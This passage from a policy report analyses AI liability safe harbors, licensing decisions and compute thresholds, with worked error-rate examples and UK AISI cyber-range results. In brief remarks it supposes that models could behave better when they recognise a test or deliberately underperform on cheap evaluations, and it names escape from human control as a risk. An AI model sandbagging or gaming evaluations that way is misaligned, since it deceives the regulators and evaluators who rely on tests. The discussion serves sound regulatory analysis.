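The disclosure rule makes hiding test results risky. It does less about tests a company never ran, since a court can only order the company to produce evidence it has. In that case, the victim would have to rely on the other presumptions.

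### What forfeits protection, and when it expires

Nearly every design withdraws protection for serious misconduct. Ball would remove it if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the RISE Act would remove it if the developer was reckless or acted willfully. These exceptions keep a company from using a certificate to excuse a danger it knew about, but they can also discourage it from looking for dangers. The California analysts saw this problem in the original SB 813, which would have rewarded companies for not examining the certified models they used, because nobody could then show that they had intended the harm.

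Ohio's bill would address part of this problem by requiring each verifier's plan to include continuing monitoring. A developer that didn't cooperate would lose its verification. A bill could also require specific searches as a condition of protection, such as reviewing logs for break-ins like those Anthropic found in 2026.

Ohio's bill and the original SB 813 would both require the certificate to be valid when the injury happened, not just when the developer released the model. That gives the developer a reason to maintain its safeguards. The requirement is harsh on developers that publish a model's weights, because they can't recall the copies when a certificate lapses. A drafter could protect these developers based on what they did at release, but that protection might then cover copies of a dangerous model for years.

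Annual audits are probably too slow on their own. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so he would certify the company rather than each model. The RISE Act would give a developer 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose protection only for later harm that the delay caused.

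Ohio would let a verifier change its methods as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. A verifier could then replace an outdated test quickly, but it could also use a weaker test for months before anyone stopped it.

The table compares the designs as of early December 2026. For the bills that have not passed, it is based on the latest steps recorded in PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* and BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

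| Design | What triggers it | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Certification by a licensed private body | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by others | Proposal |
| California SB 813 | An audit that follows an identified standard | Evidence for the court to consider | Signed September 9, 2026; verifier criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| RISE Act | Publishing and updating specified documents | Immunity for errors in professional use | In a Senate committee in mid-2026 |
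| Ohio HB 628 | Verification for the risk that caused the injury | Strong presumption against liability | Committee hearings in March 2026 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Conduct that would be a tort or crime if a person did it | Strict liability and a presumed mental state | Held for further study in March 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Following the code or a harmonized standard | Helps show compliance to the regulator | In force; the code serves until harmonized standards are available |
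| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Refusal to disclose, a broken safety rule, an obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty of proof | Presumption of defect, causation or both | Applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026 |

### What happens when the test is weak

A safe harbor based on a test also gives legal protection to dangerous models that pass by mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test passes 95% of the safe models and 40% of the dangerous ones. About 86 safe models and 4 dangerous ones will pass. Certification is useful here, since only about 4.5% of the certified models are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the models, but the 4 dangerous models get the same protection as the safe ones.

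Now suppose developers learn what the test contains and train their models to pass it, so that 90% of the dangerous models pass. About 9.5% of certified models are now dangerous, almost the same as if nobody had tested them. The certificate now provides almost no evidence of safety, but it still gives developers the same legal protection. That protection would give them another reason to train for the test. Even without bad intent from developers, dangerous models could pass if they behave better when they recognize a test.

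The standard can also fall behind the models. On the cyber range, the average number of steps Claude models completed doubled in about five months. An annual audit could have missed that entire change. The Business Software Alliance warned that states approving verifiers too early may favor particular benchmarks before anyone knows which ones are good. Companies that have paid to meet a standard may then resist replacing it.

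A weak test also makes a developer less willing to spend on safety. Suppose a $20 million monitoring system would reduce the damages a developer expects to pay for misuse by $50 million. A developer liable for those damages would buy it. But if the developer has a full safe harbor and its certifier doesn't require the system, buying it saves nothing in damages, and the public is left with a risk that would have been worth removing.

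### How far the safeguards limit the damage

Supporters of these designs can reply that few of them offer unconditional immunity. A presumption does preserve some of the incentive. If it halved the developer's expected damages, the monitoring system would still save the developer $25 million, so the developer would still buy it for $20 million. It would not buy a $30 million system, even though the benefit to society would also exceed that cost. The harder the presumption is to rebut, the less incentive remains. A drafter could preserve more of it by letting the victim rebut the presumption with evidence that the test could not have detected the danger, but Ohio's list does not include that ground.

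Periodic revision helps when somebody knows of a better test. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license once technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. But to find out that the methods were obsolete, the state would need a way to judge them without relying on the verifier's own results, and few state agencies have the staff for that.

Ohio's bill also uses real harm as a signal. The attorney general would have to revoke the license if a verified model caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent, although the state could offer a chance to fix the problem first. This needs no test, but it would treat one accident as proof of a bad verifier. Imagine a verifier that has approved 50 models, each with an independent 2% chance of causing such a harm in a year. The chance of at least one is

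1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Even a competent verifier could expect revocation within a couple of years. A better rule would compare the number of actual harms with the number the verifier's standard predicted, but this comparison is possible only for fairly common harms.

Withdrawing legal protection for known dangers is valuable when a company has found a danger and ignored it, but it does nothing about dangers that both the company and the verifier missed, as happens when tests are weak.

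These safeguards work best for common failures that testers can reproduce. A chatbot's harmful response to users who mention suicide is a plausible example. Testers can run thousands of realistic conversations, and the company can compare the results with real use. A legislature could reasonably grant a presumption for such failures, provided the victim could challenge the test. For biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control, nobody can yet show that passing a test makes the harm unlikely. Treating an audit as evidence, as SB 813 does, lets a careful developer benefit from its work while still letting the victim show what the audit missed.

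## Deciding whether a model or developer qualifies for a license

A licensing authority has to grant or refuse a license in advance, even when the test results are unclear, whereas a court hears a case only after the harm and can weigh an audit alongside other evidence.

### What the authority licenses

A license could cover a training run, a model or a company. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the applicant can submit only its plans, its security arrangements, results from its earlier models and a forecast of the new model's capabilities. For a finished model, it can submit test results, a description of the safeguards and a release plan. A company license would depend on staff, procedures and track record, much like Ball's scheme for certifying developers, so the authority would be approving models it has never seen.

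A model license also has to specify which version of the model it covers. In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. An authority might want a separate license for each version, and another if OpenAI wanted to publish the weights. AISI's results are most relevant to a license for the weights, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards. To license the public version, the authority would also need to know how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them, which AISI's test didn't measure.

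### Conditions an inspector can check

A regulator has to estimate risk to apply some license conditions, such as a rule that a model must not substantially help a novice build a biological weapon. Other conditions require only an inspection, which can check whether a developer limits who can copy its model weights, employs enough qualified people to monitor its systems, and reports incidents within a set number of days.

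Bommasani and colleagues take a broad view of what counts as evidence for AI policy, partly because AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They recommend incident reporting and whistleblower protection as ways to gather information, not as license conditions. But an authority could require both for a license and check compliance without knowing how dangerous a model is. Similarly, an inspector could have found the fault behind the 2026 break-ins by checking whether the environment used for Claude models' cyber tests had a route to the internet.

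Such conditions reduce theft and careless accidents, but they do little to stop a well-run company from selling a dangerous model to any paying customer. How strict they should be also depends on what the model can do, because protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service costs far more than protecting them from a lone criminal, and the model's capabilities determine whether the extra expense is worthwhile.

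### Who has to prove what

A model with no test results gets a license if the authority has to prove that the model is dangerous, but not if the applicant has to prove that it is safe. In the US, drug makers have to prove that their products are safe.

A developer can't literally prove that a model is safe, because the 3/n bound on its failure rate stays above zero no matter how many test runs are clean. The authority therefore has to state how much confidence is enough.

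When the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator can also order more tests or grant a license limited to vetted customers, rather than approving or refusing outright. More tests take time, though, and the protection a limited license offers depends on how well customers are vetted.

### A screening example

In a hypothetical example, developers apply to license 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and the authority refuses every flagged model.

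- Dangerous models refused: 50 × 0.80 = 40
- Dangerous models licensed: 50 − 40 = 10
- Safe models refused: 950 × 0.10 = 95
- Safe models licensed: 950 − 95 = 855

The authority licenses 865 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and refuses 135, 95 of which are safe. The test classifies 895 of the 1,000 models correctly, yet 70% of the refusals are mistakes because safe models are much more common than dangerous ones. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

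| Change | Dangerous models licensed | Safe models refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 95 | 70% |
| Only 5 models are dangerous | 1 | About 100 | 96% |
| 200 models are dangerous | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 30 | 95 | 83% |
| The test flags only 2% of safe models | 10 | 19 | 32% |

Mistaken refusals outnumber mistaken licenses in every row, but the two errors aren't equally bad. The original inputs give 95 mistaken refusals and 10 mistaken licenses, so the two errors do the same total harm if licensing one dangerous model is 9.5 times as bad as refusing one safe model. The ratio may well be lower if the danger is bad legal advice, which would make the refusals the bigger problem, but it is far higher if the danger is an engineered pandemic.

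A real authority might review ten frontier models a year. At the original rates, it would refuse about one safe model every year and license a dangerous one about once a decade. The refused developer would complain at once, while the dangerous model might go unnoticed for years, so an authority that responded to complaints would probably become more lenient. It would also have trouble learning from its refusals, because customers never use a refused model and no record of ordinary use can show that it was safe.

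### How the burden of proof moves the errors

Suppose that, of the 50 dangerous models, 30 clearly fail the test, 5 clearly pass and 15 get an unclear result. Of the 950 safe models, 20 clearly fail, 760 clearly pass and 170 get an unclear result. The original figures come from a cutoff in the middle of the unclear range. The burden of proof instead decides every unclear case the same way.

| Rule for unclear results | Dangerous models licensed | Safe models refused |
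|---|---|---|
| License them, because the authority must prove danger | 20 | 20 |
| Use the middle cutoff | 10 | 95 |
| Refuse them, because the applicant must prove safety | 5 | 190 |

Moving from the top rule to the middle cutoff stops 10 more dangerous models but refuses 75 more safe ones, or 7.5 for each dangerous model stopped. Moving on to the bottom rule stops only 5 more dangerous models and refuses 19 more safe ones for each. Putting the full burden on the applicant is therefore worthwhile only if licensing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That is easy to believe for catastrophic risks, but it is a value judgment that testing cannot settle.

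A better test reduces both kinds of error. Suppose further testing correctly settles 10 of the 15 unclear dangerous models and 130 of the 170 unclear safe ones. If the applicant carries the burden of proof, the authority still licenses 5 dangerous models but refuses 60 safe ones instead of 190. If the authority carries it, it licenses 10 dangerous models instead of 20 and still refuses 20 safe ones. The choice of who carries the burden still matters, but much less, because only 45 models remain unclear instead of 185.

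Letting applicants retake the test also shifts the errors toward licensing dangerous models. A dangerous model that has a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. About 24 of the 50 dangerous models would get licenses, while only about 1 of the 950 safe models would fail all three times. Unlimited retests would in effect return the burden of proof to the authority, even if the statute places it on the developer. The authority could prevent this by counting every attempt, including those the developer ran privately, but it would need access to the developer's records.

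### How much testing EU law allows

An authority may not be free to demand better tests. The EU doesn't license general-purpose models, but its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced ones to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law requires such demands to be proportionate, and the same principle would bind an EU licensing authority. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for tests. Both lead authors work at the European AI Office, which enforces the evaluation requirement, but they write in a personal capacity.

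A proportionate measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about the risk in question, which Mougan and colleagues break down into four criteria:

- It is realistic, meaning that it reflects real conditions such as incomplete information.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, reveals little.
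- It is specific to the risk, for example because it measures a skill that an attack would require.
- It is rigorous, which means valid, reliable and in line with technical standards.

A suitable test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to build and run the test, as well as any intrusion on the business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The regulator then weighs the information gained from the test against its burden, considering how risky the model seems and how large the developer is.

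Mougan and colleagues apply this to the danger that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, comparing three existing tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the code sections containing planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success with help is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, but the tester has to set up several connected systems. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws, so its results are more realistic and statistically more reliable, but it appears to cost the most.

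All three tests pass the necessity step because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can match at a lower burden, so the choice between them depends on the balancing step. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test such as HonestCyberEval and moving to the costlier ones if the model does well or other signs point to higher risk. This saves money on weak models, but a model that deliberately underperformed on the cheap test might never be given the costlier ones.

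The comparison gives no figures for how much each test reveals or how burdensome it is, and Mougan and colleagues present it as a simplified illustration. They acknowledge that how to measure the information a test provides and weigh it against the burden is still an open research problem.

Weak measurement science therefore also weakens the legal case for requiring a test. If nobody has shown that a test is valid, a developer can argue that it isn't suitable. If the regulator can't show that an expensive test reveals more than a cheap one, the developer can argue that only the cheap one is necessary. For the balancing step, the regulator must estimate the model's risk, which it may be unable to do without the test it wants to require.

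These arguments wouldn't always succeed. Before any test, the regulator can use rough indicators such as the training data, the number of likely users or a plan to publish the weights. EU law also includes the precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues think gives considerable weight to testing until the regulator is adequately confident. Courts also allow regulators some discretion over complex technical questions, though a regulator with strong evidence for its test doesn't have to rely on that discretion.

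### How quickly the cyber tests went out of date

A test that is sensitive in the spring may no longer be sensitive by the end of the year. The 32-step simulated attack behind the earlier $12 billion damage estimate is AISI's "The Last Ones", which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it but failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

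In May, AISI reported better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The results of 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones came from two versions with the same name, so the difference may not be due only to chance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports GPT-5.5's result from the same round.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still got in.

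| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
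| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Evaluators can still distinguish the two models by time and cost, but no longer by success rate.

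Because of a setup error, the models in the test behind the December result started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The test therefore shows that they can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. The error affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because that range also starts after the attacker has gained access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

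If a license condition required that a model be unable to break into a hardened network from outside, AISI's result would be inconclusive, and the decision would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the condition instead covered any takeover of a hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra would clearly fail it, at least with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network.

The choice of test matters as much as the wording. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have received a license if the authority refused models for solving Elite challenges, but not if it refused them for solving Zero Energy.

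### Expiry and renewal

The cyber results are a good reason to put an expiry date on a company license. If an authority in April had given a developer a two-year license, on evidence that the best models could take over only weakly defended networks, the license would still cover models that can take over hardened ones.

A license for a single model needs an expiry date too, even if the model never changes. A later test with better elicitation or a larger token budget could reveal abilities that the first test missed, and users may find ways around the safeguards. Because developers may also change a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the license should name the version it covers and lapse when a new one replaces it.

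An expiry date also moves the burden of proof from the authority to the developer. The authority would normally have to show that something had gone wrong to revoke an open-ended license, but when a license expires, the developer has to reapply and show that the old evidence still holds. The authority can then ask for a test that didn't exist at the time of the first application.

The right license term depends partly on how fast the authority can produce new tests. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17, and AISI published its results on December 1. Waiting for those results would have held up the release by about two weeks. But building the range took five months, and two of the first three models to attempt it solved it. With a six-month term, the authority would have to start on the next test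 almost as soon as it finished the last one. A longer term would be easier to run, with early renewal after a serious incident, a new version or a marked rise in test scores.

A refusal should also have a review date. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that models with published weights trail the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. Once anyone can download a model of similar ability, a refused model adds much less risk, and continuing to refuse it mostly hurts its developer and customers. But AISI warns that the lag it has measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the authority should check which open models are available at the time of the review.

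## Setting and updating a compute threshold

A regulator can sort models by training compute without a finished model or an up-to-date test, so it avoids some of a licensing authority's problems. Developers plan large training runs, so they can estimate the number of operations before they start. Heim and Koessler (2024) add in *Training Compute Thresholds* that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the figure without seeing the model's design. Developers also can't easily escape the rule by using less compute, since that usually produces a weaker model.

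### Estimating training compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The standard estimate for a transformer is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

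6 × 120 billion × 15 trillion = 1.08 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the EU's line.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that shares its main title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed calculation.

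A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieve, usually 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak, that cluster would perform 10^25 operations in about 18 days. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both estimates, since a large gap between them could reveal a false report.

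The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% in estimates of training compute. For the model with 120 billion parameters, the estimate could range from about 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model could be above or below the threshold. Few models are that close to it, though, and estimates of risk are much less accurate.

### Choosing where to put the line

Estimating a model's compute is the only part of the task that needs no evaluations. To choose a threshold, a legislator has to:

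1. Choose the risk that the rule should catch, such as help with cyberattacks.
2. Find out how the relevant ability varies with training compute.
3. Decide how many harmless models the rule may include and how many dangerous ones it may miss.
4. Set the line accordingly.
5. Fix a date for reviewing it.

Research on scaling laws helps with the second step. As developers add compute, models get steadily better at predicting the next token. But a legislator cares about abilities such as hacking, and only tests can connect those abilities to compute. According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

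Suppose a regulator has tested 100 models with these results:

| Training compute | Models | Dangerous, according to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 60 | 1 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 30 | 6 |
| Above 10^26 | 10 | 5 |

A threshold of 10^26 covers 5 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones. Lowering it to 10^25 adds 6 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones, or 4 harmless models for each dangerous one. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 1 dangerous model and 59 harmless ones, so 10^25 looks like a sensible choice.

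But suppose weak elicitation had missed another 5 dangerous models in the lowest group. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would then add only 9 harmless models for each dangerous one, and the regulator might prefer that. A regulator relying on poor tests can therefore set the threshold in the wrong place, even if officials later measure compute accurately.

### Where 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 came from

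*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that no policy using a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP has justified that number over a higher or lower one.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded. Developers of models above it had to notify the government and share their red-teaming results. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. The threshold reflected a general expectation that larger models would bring new dangers, since there were no known models of that size to test.

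The EU had somewhat more basis for its threshold of 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose it to capture models as capable as the most advanced at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. People had used and tested models of this size, and Heim and Koessler thought such models might already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities. But the threshold was a way to identify the leading models and didn't measure how much risk they posed.

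The evidence for the 10^23 threshold was the weakest. Biden's order applied this threshold to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. Heim and Koessler found little research on how abilities scale with compute in biology, where data quality matters more than it does for general models. Specialized biology tools also use about 100 times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover a large number of laboratories.

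### How many models are over the lines

Epoch AI has identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that it can't rule out. It estimates that only two of the 33 exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. These are minimum counts for late 2026, because the list ends with models from mid-2025.

For now, there are projections of how many models will exceed a given threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 for the end of 2028.

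The number of models above a threshold matters to a regulator with few staff. Erben and colleagues suggest using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. If Epoch's central projection is right, even that threshold already covers 30 models, although some of them will be old.

### How fast the compute needed for an ability falls

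Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, but estimates of how quickly the required compute falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a severalfold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. It tracks how much compute the most efficient model needed to reach a given score at each date. That compute fell 60-fold a year by a weighted average across scores, and 16-fold by the median. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still gave the range as 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

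Part of the disagreement is about what to count. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post thinks 60 is too high and 3 is too low. Estimates based only on the main training run are too low for this purpose because they leave out later training and learning from other models' outputs. Estimates based on benchmark scores include both, but can also count gains specific to the benchmarks.

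The table shows what these rates would mean for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall | Compute needed in one year | Compute needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A compute threshold of 10^25 would still cover models with the ability after two years at the lowest rate, but would miss them within one year at the highest rate.

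Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If later gains follow the same pattern, the compute needed for modest abilities may fall more slowly than one would expect from the figures for the largest models.

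A regulator should not lower a training compute threshold tenfold because the price of using models fell tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold each year, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Better algorithms account for only about a threefold fall each year.

### Whether to move the line up or down

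The largest training runs keep growing, even as the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. A threshold meant to cover the leading models should therefore rise, while one meant to cover a fixed level of ability should fall.

EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If its threshold of 10^25 operations had risen fivefold a year since then to keep up with the largest training runs, it would now be about 1.25 × 10^27. If it had instead fallen by a factor of only three a year, to track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, it would be about 3.7 × 10^23. The first figure is more than 3,000 times the second, so no single number can track both the largest runs and a fixed ability for long.

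Heim and Koessler think the Act's wording favors the first purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues favor this purpose and treat lowering the threshold as a last resort, because that could bring many older models into scope. The drawback is that models with a dangerous ability can drop out of scope just as more developers become able to build them. Raising the threshold is safe only if society has adapted to that ability or other rules cover it, and a regulator would need evidence about risk to know whether either is true.

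### Gains that the count can miss

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Suppose a developer uses a model trained with 10^26 operations to teach a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues would add the compute the larger model uses for teaching, but not the 10^26 operations used to train it.

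The AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which AI models produce for training other models, toward a model's total. But auditors may be unable to tell which texts in a data set are synthetic or which model wrote them. If a developer merges ten models that took 10^25 operations each, the total could be 10^26 if all ten count, or 10^25 if only the largest does. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest by default, but they acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

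Training after the main run can add a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements are worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In 2024 they preferred not to count this later training, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. A year later, Heim and his co-authors on the Commission study recommended counting, by default, all compute that directly changes the model. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

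Users can also get more out of a model by adding compute when they run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. This is why larger token budgets helped models on the cyber range. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it, although an older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more compute. Including this compute in the threshold would make the measure much less simple, because a developer can't know before training how much future users will use.

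### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models now often outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. But training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, almost twice as many as BLOOM, which was trained on about 366 billion tokens. Her comparison of Llama-3 8B with Falcon 180B is stronger evidence, because Falcon took about five times as much compute and still did worse.

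Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They would use compute as a first filter to decide which models regulators should hear about and developers should test. If the tests find little danger, the developer should be able to drop any precautions it took because of the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they would not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

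This works well for harmless models above the threshold, because later tests can correct the mistake, but less well for dangerous models below it, which may never get those tests. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other rules to catch such models, and the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, but somebody has to notice the model first.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. This would limit the regulator's workload but let older abilities drop out of scope. She would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An index that included test results might predict risk better, but nobody could calculate it before training.

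Bommasani and colleagues conclude in the California report that training compute "should not be used alone" and, if governments use it at all, may work best as a first filter. Their position is close to Heim and Koessler's, but less enthusiastic about compute. The report points out that compute doesn't measure how a company distributes a model or how many people depend on it. It recommends choosing a metric that fits the purpose of the rule, such as test results for misuse or the number of users for widespread disruption. But it acknowledges that nobody has settled which risk evaluations are trustworthy enough, and that developers of open models may not know how many users they have.

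### Reporting triggers and hard caps

How much evidence a threshold needs depends on what happens to a developer that crosses it. If the developer only has to notify the government and share test results, a rough threshold is enough. Including a harmless model requires some paperwork and staff time, and the regulator learns something from each report. Crossing the EU's threshold has larger consequences because developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but they can contest the classification.

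A threshold can also determine who needs permission to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Under this scheme, a threshold set too low would delay harmless projects, but the authority could still approve them.

A hard cap forbids any training run above a certain size. If the cap is too low, people lose the benefits of models that would have been safe, and nobody can discover the mistake by testing those models, because they don't exist. If it is too high, developers can legally train the models it was meant to prevent. Legislators therefore need evidence that the danger becomes unacceptable near the cap. That evidence has to come largely from smaller models, and compute is a poor predictor of which new abilities will appear at larger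 scales. A ban on training is a high-stakes decision, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against basing such decisions directly on compute thresholds.

Supporters of a cap can reply that waiting for better evidence could be catastrophic. That is a reason to choose a cautious number, but it doesn't determine which one. They would also have to keep lowering the cap as training became more efficient. *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous training could eventually run on small, unmonitored clusters, or even on a single consumer graphics chip.

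How soon that might happen depends on the rate of progress, which is disputed. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^13 operations a second performs about 1.3 × 10^21 in a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, the requirement would fall to that level in about ten years if it shrank threefold a year, and in less than three years if it shrank 60-fold a year. Neither rate is certain to last that long, but a legislator who sets a cap and schedules its reductions has to choose a rate. With a reporting rule, regulators can start with a rough threshold and use the reports to improve it.

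## Rebutting or overriding the EU's compute presumption of systemic risk

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but evidence from the developer can overturn that presumption. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. Both cases depend on what the model can do, so a dispute requires the testing that the threshold otherwise lets officials skip.

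### How the Act classifies a model

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the AI Act's text as of July 27, 2026, gives two grounds for classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

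The procedure is in the European Commission's *Article 52*:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. With the notice, the provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class.
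4. The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
5. After six months, the provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months to ask again.

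The reassessment in step 5 is available only for designated models. Article 52 gives no similar right to a provider whose argument is rejected in step 3.

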